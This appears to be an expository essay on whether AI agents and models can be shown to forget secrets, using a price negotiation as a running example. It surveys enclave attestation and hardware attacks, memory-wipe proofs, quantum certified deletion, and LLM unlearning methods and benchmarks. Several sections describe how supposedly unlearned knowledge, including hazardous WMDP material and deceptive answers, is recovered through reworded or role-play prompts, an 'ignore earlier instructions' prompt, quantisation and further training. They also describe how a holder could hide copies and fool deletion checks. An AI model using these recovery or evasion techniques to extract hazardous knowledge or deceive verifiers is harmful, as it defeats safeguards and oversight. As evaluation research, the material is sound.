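The program may also contain mistakes. Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as "identity, not behavior", since the chip will accurately measure a program even if it has a hidden flaw or a deliberate back door. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher using Apple's simulated server found such a flaw in the service's startup software, which could send a server's internal monitoring data to an outsider. Apple paid 150,000 dollars for the discovery. The reward suggests outside inspection works, but Apple had already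 published the faulty software.

Some information leaks even when the code is correct. The server's operator can see when an enclave communicates and how long its operations take. If agents bargain for longer when their prices are close, the firm can get a rough idea of how close the prices were from the length of the talks.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is reliable only if the chip's signing key stays secret. Anyone who obtains that key can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist, and the seller's agent would then send its figure to an ordinary computer.

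*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with physical access attaches a device to a server's memory and extracts secrets from enclaves. A software update can't fully fix this, because the processor's encryption hardware has to change. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail extracted a key that attestation depends on in Intel's technology for protecting virtual machines. The same paper presents an attack on an older generation of AMD processors that needs no physical access and lets an attacker forge reports from the affected chips. Asad and colleagues note that the initial weakness the attack exploited has since been patched.

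AMD's design assumes that whoever houses the server won't tamper with it, so the technology doesn't promise to withstand physical attacks. Asad and colleagues, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, argue that the recent attacks confirm that AMD was right to set this limit. AMD has nevertheless added some defences. Its newer software checks for one kind of memory tampering when the server starts and includes the result in the attestation report, although *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a later attack that evades such checks. Apple, by contrast, counts attackers with physical access among those it must defend against. Its servers can't identify which user sent a request, so someone who broke into one server couldn't choose whose data to steal.

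For the seller of the press, a lot depends on who has the server. *TEE Anchor* considers servers in guarded data centres more resistant, because an attacker has to reach the hardware. If the printing firm keeps the server in its own office, it has both a motive to extract the figure and the ability to open the case. The seller's agent would do better to insist on a data centre that neither side controls. An attestation report can identify the chip but doesn't give its location, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding a separate "proof of cloud" to guard against physical access.

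## The case that forgetting cannot be proved

A holder can keep a copy somewhere that it never shows to anyone. Sceptics think this possibility defeats every attempt to prove that a holder has forgotten something. Their argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who can read ordinary digital information can copy it, and copying leaves no mark on the original.
2. A holder with a hidden copy can send every message that an honest holder would send.
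3. The verifier sees only messages.

If all three are true, the verifier can't tell the two holders apart. Cryptographers mostly treat this as too obvious to need a theorem. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019), in *Proving Erasure*, write that a server cannot prove it kept no secret backup, because nobody can detect the copying. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) calls such proofs impossible with ordinary data for the same reason, and Garg and colleagues mention the point only in passing. This impossibility is also the extreme case of Zhou and colleagues' bound for deceptive providers. If the two conversations are identical, the distance D is zero, and any test that accepts 95% of honest holders also accepts 95% of holders with a hidden copy.

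In the press negotiation, an employee of the printing firm could save the 74,000-euro figure to a memory stick before the seller's agent asks for deletion. If the firm then deletes every other copy, its agent bargains like the twin that was never exposed to the figure, the agent's model contains no trace of it, and any proof the agent gives about its databases is true. The employee can still retrieve the figure from the stick in the spring.

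The argument doesn't show that the firm probably has such a stick. If the seller's agent starts out thinking honest deletion is seven times as likely as deliberate copying, it should still think so after any number of messages that both kinds of firm would send. The argument also doesn't rule out tests that expose careless firms, or proofs that a particular database or model no longer contains the figure. It applies only if the holder could read the information, which enclaves are designed to prevent.

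### Filling all the memory

A hidden copy takes up memory. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik proposed filling a small device's whole memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else. Suppose the figure is on a wireless sensor with 640 kilobytes of memory. The verifier sends 640 kilobytes of random data, and the device writes it over everything it holds, then sends it back.

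Nobody can compress random data, so a device that keeps something else has to guess the part it had no room for. The number 74,000 takes up 17 bits in binary, so a device that kept it would have to guess 17 random bits, with a 1 in 131,072 chance of success. Very short secrets are harder to rule out. A device that kept a single bit, such as whether the seller would go below 80,000, would pass half the time. The verifier would have to repeat the test with fresh random data, and the device's chance of passing ten rounds in a row would be about one in a thousand.

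Sending all the data back is slow, so the device can instead return a short code calculated from it. An ordinary hash wouldn't prove that the device had stored the data, because the device could calculate the hash as the data arrived. Perito and Tsudik use a code that depends on a key, and the key is the last 128 bits of the data, so the device can't start calculating until it has received everything. On a real sensor, sending the data took about 59 seconds, and calculating the code took between 28 and 95 seconds.

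They also suggest checking only a sample of the memory. If the 640 kilobytes form 5,120 blocks and hidden software occupies 51 of them, their formula gives a 99.4% chance that checking 512 blocks will detect it. But the price fits in one block, so the same check would detect it only about 10% of the time.

The proof works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and the device cannot get outside help. If the sensor really has 641 kilobytes, it can pass the test with a kilobyte left over, which is enough to store the price nearly 500 times. If it can reach a laptop, it could forward the random data there, keep its own memory as it was, and fetch the data back when asked. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has modified the hardware and that the device communicates only with the verifier during the test. They suggest jamming its radio to enforce the second assumption.

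Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replace complete isolation with the assumption that the device's link to any helper is relatively slow. The verifier can then set a time limit that is too short for the device to get outside help. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes a protocol that needs less computation than an earlier design but erases only a small fraction of the memory.

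AI servers have far more memory than a sensor. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey for the engineering firm Amodo Design, applies Bursuc and colleagues' method to NVIDIA's H200 chips. The server generates the filler data itself from a short seed, and the verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. A server that hadn't stored the data would have to recalculate it before the time limit, which is one millisecond in the post's example. Its main processor can calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recreating a missing value takes at least 65,536.

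From these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. The operator has to wipe everything at once, because otherwise the server could move the secret from one disk to another during the test. Some memory is always left unwiped because the wiping program itself needs space. samdorey hopes to keep this below one gibibyte, but that could still hold about 500 million copies of the price. The method therefore seems better suited to ruling out a hidden AI model, which takes up many gigabytes, than a hidden price.

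The seller's agent could not use it against the printing firm in any case, because the firm's total memory includes phones, cloud accounts and the minds of its staff. Nobody knows how large that memory is, and nobody can isolate it for an hour.

### Information that nobody can copy

Quantum physics allows exceptions to the premise that anyone who can read information can copy it. A single particle of light can carry a bit in either of two ways, which we can call upright and diagonal. Someone who measures it the right way gets the bit, but measuring it the wrong way gives a random result and destroys the original bit. A person who doesn't know which way to measure therefore can't make a reliable copy.

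Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, used this to design a message whose recipient can prove that it has given up the chance to read it:

1. The sender draws random bits and puts each on its own particle, some upright and some diagonal. The pattern is part of a secret key.
2. The sender scrambles the message with the upright bits and more random bits from the key, and sends the scrambled message together with the particles.
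3. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle diagonally and reports the results. The report is an ordinary string of bits.
4. The sender checks the results for the particles that really were diagonal. If they are correct, the recipient has almost certainly destroyed the upright bits.
5. Even if the key leaks later, the recipient can't unscramble the message.

A recipient that measured every particle upright to save the bits it needs would get each diagonal bit right only half the time. With 40 diagonal bits, it would pass about once in a trillion attempts.

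A server that reads just a few particles is less likely to be caught. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf's simpler scheme mixes diagonal "trap bits" into an unscrambled message. With 1,000 message bits and 100 traps, a server that secretly reads one bit is caught only 4.5% of the time. Broadbent and Islam solve this problem by hashing the upright bits before using them to scramble the message, so that knowing a few of them reveals almost nothing.

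The protocol needs only simple quantum devices, and *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) reports a laboratory demonstration with photons. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) shows how a customer with an ordinary computer could upload data to a quantum server and later check that the server has deleted it. The customer could also check, without destroying the data, that no third party has taken a usable copy. The tradeoff is that the guarantee depends on a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. A server with unlimited computing power could work out the quantum state from the ordinary messages exchanged during the upload, and nobody can force it to delete those messages.

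None of this applies to information the holder has already read. Broadbent and Islam compare their scheme to a locked safe that the recipient returns unopened. The recipient must not get the key until it has proved deletion, because with the key it could read the message without disturbing the particles and then still produce a valid proof. The buyer's agent had to read the 74,000 figure to use it in the negotiation, and after that the figure was ordinary text.

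Certified deletion could still help with information that somebody stores but may never open. The seller could deposit its lowest price in encrypted form, and it would be unlocked only if both sides agreed to exchange figures. If the talks failed before then, the buyer's firm could prove that it can no longer read the price. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) points out that with ordinary encryption, the firm could keep the encrypted copy and read it years later if the key leaked or someone broke the encryption.

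### What an honest holder owes

A holder is *deletion-compliant* if it meets the leave-no-trace standard that Garg and colleagues set for honest holders. In symbols, for every test A that someone could run on its memory and its communication with others,

|Pr[A says "received" | data sent and deleted] − Pr[A says "received" | data never sent]| ≤ ε

where ε is negligibly small. The condition is strict about details. If a firm stores supplier records side by side and leaves a gap where it deleted one, the gap reveals that a record was there and perhaps how long it was.

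The basic definition is even stricter about third parties. It bars a holder from passing the data to anyone else, because the holder could then no longer guarantee its deletion. The printing firm would fail the definition as soon as it stored its transcripts with a cloud company, even if both later deleted everything.

Garg and colleagues therefore add a conditional version. The firm may share the data with others that handle deletion properly, as long as it passes on every deletion request. If the cloud company follows the rules and the firm forwards the seller's request, no trace should remain with either of them. If the figure turns up anyway, the cloud company is at fault. But if the firm gave the figure to a rival buyer that ignores such requests, the guarantee does not apply. In practice, to comply, a firm has to keep a record of what data it shared and with whom.

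In *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, Godin and Lamontagne (2022) object that the basic definition excludes any service whose users see each other's data. On a message board, for example, other people have already read a post by the time someone deletes it. Their alternative separates deletion from privacy, and a holder can meet it with storage that doesn't reveal the order in which items were added and deleted. This standard is more realistic for a message board, but it gives less protection to the seller of the press, who loses money if another buyer has already read the figure.

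### The Mirror Mirror game

A cooperative holder might open everything to the verifier, including its original model and all its training data. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, studied whether an unlearned model could then pass for one that never saw the deleted data. They define success by a game:

1. The verifier chooses a dataset. The holder trains a model on it and gives the verifier the model, the training method and the unlearning method.
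2. The verifier chooses which items the model must forget.
3. The holder makes two models, one by unlearning the items and one by retraining from scratch without them.
4. The verifier receives both in random order and guesses which is which.

An unlearning method achieves *computational unlearning* if no efficient verifier can do noticeably better than guessing. In a black-box version, the verifier can only query the two models.

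Many existing unlearning methods can't achieve this. Training a neural network involves random choices, so two honest runs give different weights. If the unlearning method makes no random choices, the verifier can run it on the original model and see which of the two models matches the result exactly. Brimhall and colleagues prove that such a method always fails when training is random. Their proof applies to several popular methods and to some that come with certificates of removal.

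But a method can fail the game without leaving any information in the model. Suppose a company retrains from scratch without the deleted items, using a random seed that it has published. The verifier can repeat the run, get exactly the same weights and win every time, although the retrained model never saw the items. The proof therefore shows that the verifier can recognise the procedure, which is much weaker than showing that the model remembers something.

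Brimhall and colleagues also consider adding random noise to a model's answers, as differential privacy does. Small differences add up over many questions. If the privacy parameter ε is 0.1 for each answer, it can reach 5 after 50 answers, and a verifier's lowest possible error rate falls from about 47% to below 1%. So the noise has to be extremely strong. The verifier may also ask the model to forget its whole dataset. The noisy model then has to look like one that never learned anything, which makes it useless. The result applies only to noise in the answers and leaves open whether noise during training could work.

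In experiments on CIFAR-10, the verifier guessed correctly more than 60% of the time against all four unlearning methods, regardless of how many photos were deleted. It was always right when the models had to forget a whole class. One of its tests measured how much each model's answers differed from the original model's, and the unlearned models' answers had usually changed much less than the retrained models' answers.

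These results assume an unusually powerful verifier. Brimhall and colleagues acknowledge that withholding the original model would undermine their proofs, and that certified removal with a tight enough limit might then be an acceptable alternative. The result also depends on the type of model. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its examples and labels a new photo by looking up the most similar ones. Deleting an example gives the model that would have existed without it, so the classifier passes the game perfectly. The same is true of an agent's message store, if the agent has made nothing else from the deleted message.

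Because it is difficult to compare a model with an unknown retrained one, *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) defines forgetting differently. The definition compares how the model responds to the data it may keep with how it responds to a mixture of that data and the deleted data. If an observer can hardly tell the two sets of responses apart, the deleted data no longer stands out. A verifier can check this with only the released model and the original dataset, but somebody has to keep the deleted data for the check because it is part of that dataset.

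### Making a broken promise expensive

Sceptics don't expect proof, so they would rather deter cheating. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf describe even their quantum scheme as "more an alarm bell than a lock". It can't stop a server from leaking data, but customers can boycott or sue a server that fails the check.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* bases its plan for checking AI treaties between rival states on the same idea. It uses a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a cheater wants above all to avoid being noticed. Such a cheater will not cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the gain. This is similar to the condition that Stephenson and colleagues used for cloud providers.

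The printing firm could gain up to 16,000 euros by keeping the seller's figure. If the seller has a 5% chance of finding out, the contract needs a penalty above 320,000 euros. If audits raise the chance to 25%, a penalty above 64,000 euros is enough.

Suppose the audits also wrongly accuse 2% of honest firms. Honest firms then risk the penalty too, so it has to exceed 16,000 / (0.25 − 0.02), or about 70,000 euros, to deter cheating. At that penalty, an honest firm would lose 1,400 euros per negotiation on average, and might reasonably refuse to sign. If one firm in ten cheats, only about 58% of the accused firms are guilty. Cankaya warns that a cheat who can blame a malfunction has less to fear, and that treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy an agreement. The parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate an alarm.

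Random audits work best against repeated cheating. In Cankaya's plan, the operator of a data centre commits to a record of all its computing work, and the verifier later checks a random sample. If the verifier checks 1% of the work and a secret project needs 300 separate jobs, the verifier has a 95% chance of checking at least one of them. Copying a price takes only one job, so the chance of checking it is 1%.

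The seller can also limit the damage by revealing less. If its agent says only that it would accept 80,000 euros, the firm learns about 10,000 euros of bargaining room instead of 16,000. The seller could give each buyer a slightly different figure, so that it can trace a leaked figure to the buyer that leaked it, but Coiteux-Roy and Wolf note that this kind of marking works only after the leaked information has surfaced.

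Defenders of proof reply that penalties also depend on detection, and the sceptics' own argument implies that nobody can detect a well-hidden copy from messages alone. Proofs with stated assumptions can improve the odds of detection. A firm that has to pass a memory wipe can't just leave the figure on a disk. To keep a copy, it needs extra hardware that the verifier doesn't know about, which an inspector might find. Cankaya's plan includes memory wipes for this reason, alongside guards, sensors and wiring checks. People also rely every day on encryption, which rests on unproved assumptions.

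This reply is convincing for a guarded data centre, where inspectors can count the machines and watch the doors, but the seller of the press can't inspect the printing firm's offices. The seller's best chance of detection is to notice that someone has used the figure, and a firm that opens at 74,000 euros in the spring can always say it guessed.

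## Does silence show that a trained model has lost the knowledge?

Suppose nobody is cheating. The printing firm trained a model on its agents' old conversations, used a standard unlearning method to remove the 74,000-euro figure, and found that the model no longer gives it. The model passes the behavioural standard if a twin that was never exposed to the figure would answer in the same way. Critics suspect that the figure is only suppressed, and expect a reworded question or a little more training to bring it back. For small models, researchers can build the twin and compare the two.

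However, a model that doesn't know an answer rarely stays silent. When Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, asked a twin which book by an invented author owed most to his father's work as a radiologist, it made up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows". The probability the twin gave to the true answer also varied widely from question to question, since some answers are easier to guess than others.

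### How the common methods work

Ordinary training raises the probability p of the right next word by reducing the loss, −log p. *Gradient ascent* instead raises the loss on the data to forget. It has no natural stopping point, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. It also pushes hardest on words that are already unlikely, because the push on a word's score is proportional to 1 − p. A word at 1% gets about ten times the push of a word at 90%. Lu and colleagues show that this objective scores a broken model that answers "keen keen keen keen" better than a properly retrained one. *Gradient difference* limits the damage by mixing in ordinary training on data the model should keep.

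*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) eases off as an answer fades. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. NPO multiplies the push of gradient ascent by

2 × r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and this factor are both 1. With β = 0.1, the factor falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely than it was at the start. An answer can become that unlikely fairly quickly, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words. SimNPO, a simpler version, drops the comparison with the original model and uses the average probability per word. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, object that NPO's push never quite reaches zero. Their own method stops pushing on a word once the model is uncertain enough about it.

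*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the activations h in a few chosen layers. It minimises

|h(text to forget) − c × u|² + α × |h(text to keep) − original h(text to keep)|²

Here u is a random direction, c sets the size of the target activation, and α sets how strongly the method preserves everything else. After training, the later layers receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden topic comes up.

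All these methods reward a change in the model's outputs or activations on the supplied examples. A very small change to the weights can be enough to produce that change, and none of the methods checks whether the weights still hold the knowledge.

### What the benchmarks count as forgetting

Most studies use one of three benchmarks, and many run them through OpenUnlearning, a toolkit with one interface for the methods, data and scores.

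TOFU, the question set that Song and colleagues used, covers 200 invented authors with 20 questions each, and a model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors exist nowhere else, researchers can make a twin by training a model on the remaining authors only. TOFU's best-known score, *forget quality*, starts from a ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the correct answer

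Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares these ratios in the unlearned model with those in the twin. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference. But when the model forgets only two authors, the test has just 40 questions, so the two cumulative distributions would have to differ by about 0.30 at some point for it to report a difference at the usual 5% level. The score also doesn't measure what the model writes.

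MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures whether a model can still reproduce passages or answer questions about them, and whether membership inference can reveal that the deleted text was in the training data. It also tests larger deletion requests and several requests in a row.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests hazardous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on hacking. Guessing gives a score of about 25%. Researchers seldom have a model trained without the hazardous texts to compare against, because someone would have to filter those texts out of the training data and train a large model again. So they usually count a score near 25% as forgetting, provided the model keeps its general knowledge.

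In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) used perplexity, a standard measure, to test how badly unlearned models predict the hazardous texts. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, RMU raised perplexity by a factor of about 10,000 and NPO by a factor of about 10^31. A model that had never read the texts would do far better, because it could still predict their grammar and common words. The unlearned models therefore seem to have learned to avoid the texts.

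In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich trained a model on substitute words so that it stopped giving details about Harry Potter. Many other methods followed. By the end of 2024, several groups had shown that brief further training could bring back supposedly forgotten material. Newer work has mostly tried to measure how much comes back and to prevent its return.

### Rewording the question

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had unlearned two TOFU authors. A second model wrote questions to draw out the 40 forgotten answers, using eight styles, including role play and claims of authority, and revised its questions when they failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it contained, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful extraction.

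SimNPO had a nearly perfect forget quality of 0.999, yet 74.7% of the attacks on it succeeded. The success rate was 72.8% for NPO, 84.3% for RMU, and 87.5% for the original model, which had unlearned nothing. Multiple-choice questions were the least effective attack, with success rates between 45% and 70%.

The experiment lacks its most important comparison, because nobody attacked the twin, so these rates may not show that the models kept the knowledge. Some answers are easy to guess. One showcase success was getting the SimNPO model to say that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The scoring was also lenient. A human who checked ten replies disagreed with the automatic verdict on three, two of which were fluent inventions that had counted as leaks. A twin that invents fluent answers and gets several tries at each question might score quite highly too.

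The twin's rate would change the conclusion a great deal. On the scale that J-Access uses, where 0 is the twin and 1 is the original model, SimNPO's result is

(74.7 − twin's rate) / (87.5 − twin's rate)

This would be 0.73 if the twin gave way 40% of the time, meaning most of the knowledge would still be accessible, and 0.27 if it gave way 70% of the time. Guessing can't explain everything, since one model repeated almost word for word that an author had won the Prix Goncourt, but 74.7% is not the share of facts the model retained.

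Translating the questions into seven other languages drew out far less, with 33 leaks in 1,116 attempts, or 2.95%. Gupta and colleagues counted those leaks by word overlap, which can miss a correct answer in another language. Only Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks.

The result for image classifiers is cleaner because Hsu and colleagues compared unlearned models with retrained ones. They altered forgotten CIFAR-10 photos in ways a person would hardly notice. For more than 7% of the photos, the unlearned model recognised the altered versions better than the retrained model did.

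Changing the weights does protect against some rewording. *DUET* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate the refusals that a carefully written instruction produced. When the questioner told this model to ignore earlier instructions, its score on Harry Potter questions rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. The score of a model that just had the instruction in its prompt rose from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the original model's 40.0.

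### Rounding the weights

Companies often *quantise* a model, rounding each weight to one of a few values to save memory. Ataee and Triantafillou cite work by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which quantising a model restored knowledge it had supposedly unlearned, so knowledge can return without anyone attacking the model.

Rough arithmetic shows how rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, measured how far unlearning moves the weights of a model with about a billion of them. For NPO, the total works out at about 0.00002 per weight. If a block of weights runs from −0.08 to 0.08 and the company stores each weight as one of 16 possible values, those values are about 0.01 apart. A move of 0.00002 then changes the rounded value of only about one weight in 500, so the rounded unlearned model would be almost the same as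 the rounded original. A verifier should therefore test the model in the form the company runs.

### Training the model a little further

A *relearning test* briefly trains the unlearned model and checks whether the knowledge returns. Ataee and Triantafillou trained on 50 of the hazardous documents five times, in about 65 small updates. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's percentage of correct answers on hazardous biology, on related biology it was supposed to keep, and on general knowledge.

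| Unlearning method | Hazardous biology | The same after relearning | Related biology | The same after relearning | General knowledge before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8 | | 77.5 | | 65.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 60.0 | 77.5 | 64.7 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 62.9 |
| SimNPO | 50.2 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 60.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.8 |

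The result was equally clear for another model, Zephyr-7B. RMU had cut its average accuracy on biology and hacking from about 55% to 26%, close to guessing. Relearning raised it by 27.8 percentage points, nearly all of what it had lost.

There was no twin here either, so some of this gain could be new learning, but two results suggest that most of it wasn't. The RMU, NPO and SimNPO models started from very different scores, yet all ended within half a point of the original model's. Three other methods had removed almost nothing from the model, and the same documents raised their biology scores by less than a point, so the documents seem to contain few answers that the original model lacked. Still, a model that knew none of the material might have learned more from them.

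A low recovery is harder to interpret. Gradient ascent showed no recovery, but it had damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer general questions either. RMU also showed almost no recovery on the larger Qwen3-32B, because it had never lowered the score. Ranking methods by recovery alone would put both near the top.

TRIAGE, the framework that Ataee and Triantafillou built, helps to separate such cases without any relearning. For each weight i, it computes

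F_i = average over the texts of (slope of the loss with respect to weight i)²

and then measures how much this list of sensitivities changed during unlearning. It does so for hazardous texts, related texts and general texts. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the changes were 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2%, so the method had mostly left general text alone but had disturbed related knowledge almost as much as its target. For gradient ascent they were 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%, which is what a wrecked model looks like.

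Across the 11 models tested, a bigger change on the hazardous texts went with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65), so a bigger change isn't evidence of more thorough removal. Ataee and Triantafillou say that their measure can't be used to tell removal from suppression.

### What a never-exposed twin relearns

Researchers can separate new learning from recovery by giving the twin the same extra training. Chen and colleagues did this with TOFU. They measured *extraction strength*, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If it needs the first 5 words of a 20-word answer, the score is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. The table shows averages for a model with three billion weights.

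| Model | Before | After training on data to keep | After training on data to keep and data to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed twin | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.497 |

Before the extra training, RMU scored lower than the twin, which had never learned the material. Training on the same texts raised RMU's score by 0.70 and the twin's by 0.02, so new learning can account for only a small part of RMU's gain. The other 0.68 is good evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. NPO's gain exceeded the twin's by about 0.18.

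The same comparison can also count in a method's favor. Chen and colleagues' own method, which sets selected weights to zero, left a smaller model with a score of 0.055. Training on the forgotten authors raised the score to 0.071, which on its own would look like a partial recovery. But the twin's score rose by about as much, from 0.064 to 0.081, so the increase is not evidence that the model had kept the knowledge.

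Recovery can also happen because training repairs a damaged model. Gradient ascent had cut the smaller model's general ability from about 0.60 to 0.199. Training on the data to keep, which contained nothing about the forgotten authors, brought it back to 0.598. Extraction strength on the forgotten authors also rose, from 0.086 to 0.284, while the twin's didn't change. Here the damaged model had retained the knowledge but couldn't express it, since nobody can guess the exact wording of an invented biography.

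Repair is more misleading with multiple-choice questions. In the TRIAGE experiment, relearning also raised the RMU model's score on related biology from 60.0% to 77.5%. A model that can reason about biology again will work out some hazardous answers it never memorised, which may explain part of its recovery on the hazardous questions. Measuring that part would require a twin that knows ordinary biology but not the hazardous part.

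Companies often can't afford a twin, but they can train on one set of facts and test on another, as Song and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues went further and trained only on permitted data. RMU had cut their 14-billion-weight model's accuracy on hacking questions from 58.3% to 47.9%, and this training raised it to 55.2%, recovering about 70% of the loss. The same training barely changed the original model's score. Companies routinely train their models further, so an honest one could undo its own unlearning without noticing.

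In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) put the behavioural standard to a demanding test. They trained one small model on English and Korean and an otherwise identical model on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its answers, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same pattern in models trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

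So silence, or even a near-perfect match with the twin's answers, doesn't show that the weights have lost the knowledge. This matters a great deal if the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then do the extra training that brings the Korean back. It is a small concern if the company keeps the model on its own servers and repeats the tests after every update, because users can't get the Korean out of the model without that training.

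### Methods that resist recovery

The same experiment also pointed to a remedy. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a model that started with random weights to copy the English-only twin. The new model then learned Korean about as slowly as the twin did, because it had none of the old weights that had made relearning fast.

In practice a company has no such twin to copy, so the researchers made a teacher by suppressing the unwanted skills in a model with a standard unlearning method. They then trained a blank model on the teacher's outputs, a process called *distillation*. The new model picked up the wanted skills, but it relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than its teacher did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the teacher, and distillation helped less when the teacher was made with RMU, which had separated the two kinds of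 arithmetic poorly.

Training a blank model is expensive, so their method UNDO damages the old one instead and then repairs it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 changes nothing, and setting both α and β to 1 makes the model start from scratch. Larger values of α made relearning slower, but the repair took more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as full retraining on filtered data and took 60 to 80% of the computation. That reduction is modest, but retraining also requires finding every unwanted text in the training data, while UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of it.

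Those results come from models with about 100 million weights and skills as separate as English and Korean. The most realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion weights, and the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. The researchers shrank every weight by a quarter, added no noise, and tried seven kinds of relearning. UNDO slowed recovery in both biology and hacking, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing recovery and preserving general knowledge. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training did. Gemma-2-2B is also tiny compared with the models that companies sell in 2026.

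Chen and colleagues' zeroing method sets about 3% of the weights in certain layers to zero, choosing those whose inputs are active on the text to forget and quiet on the text to keep. Training can change a weight only when its input is active, so later training on permitted text can't easily restore these weights. The protection weakens when the trainer has the forgotten texts. In the three-billion-weight model, extraction strength then rose from 0.093 to 0.195, far below RMU's 0.755 but more than twice the twin's score. The method also cut the model's general ability from 0.66 to 0.56. On the 14-billion-weight model, relearning on permitted data recovered nothing, but a stronger version of the method had lowered general knowledge from 78.8% to 66.8%.

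Comparisons between methods can easily mislead, because a method that removes less also has less to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models that had forgotten equally well before relearning. On both datasets compared, its technique, which focuses on minor components of the activations, still gave lower accuracy after relearning.

The amount of extra training matters at least as much. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model hardened against the return of deceptive answers. After ten training examples, it answered deceptively 2.2% of the time in one run and 3.3% in another. After 25 examples, the rate was 88.3%. A verifier who stopped at ten would have passed this model, so a relearning test should continue until the twin has started to learn the material too.

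## Does deleting a message remove the secret from an agent's memory?

Deleting a message may not remove a secret from an agent's memory, because agents keep rewriting what they store and a secret can be inferred from messages that never mention it. Otherwise, forgetting should be much easier here than in a trained model, even allowing for leftovers in databases and backups, because most of what people tell an agent is stored outside the model's weights as text that a program can delete.

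### How agents write their memory

The memory layer mem0 follows a fairly typical cycle. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe these steps:

1. A message and its reply arrive. The software adds a summary of the whole conversation and the ten messages before them.
2. A language model reads all this and extracts facts worth keeping, such as "the seller would accept 74,000 euros".
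3. For each fact, the software compares embeddings and retrieves the ten most similar memories.
4. The model then adds the fact, updates an existing memory with it, deletes a memory that it contradicts, or does nothing.
5. A separate process rewrites the summary from time to time, and the next round of extraction uses the new version.

The delete operation keeps the memory up to date. It suits a user who has moved from Paris to Rome better than one who wants the agent to forget their address. A variant that stores facts as a network marks outdated links as invalid instead of removing them, so the agent can still reason about the past.

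*MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a memory with more layers. It keeps the full conversation, a summary of each day, an overall summary of those daily summaries, and a portrait of the user's personality that it also builds up day by day. Each new prompt includes the overall summary and the portrait, along with any older messages that seem relevant. If the seller of the press named its price on Monday, the figure could enter Monday's summary and then the overall one. The portrait might describe the seller as someone who gives way under pressure.

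MemoryBank does forget, but according to time and use. The strength of a memory is

R = e^(−t/S)

where t is the time since the agent last used it. S starts at 1, and each time the agent recalls the memory, S rises by 1 and t returns to 0. After one unit of time, R is 0.37 for a memory that the agent has never recalled and 0.72 for one it has recalled twice. A verifier who asks about a secret and gets an answer therefore makes the agent keep it longer.

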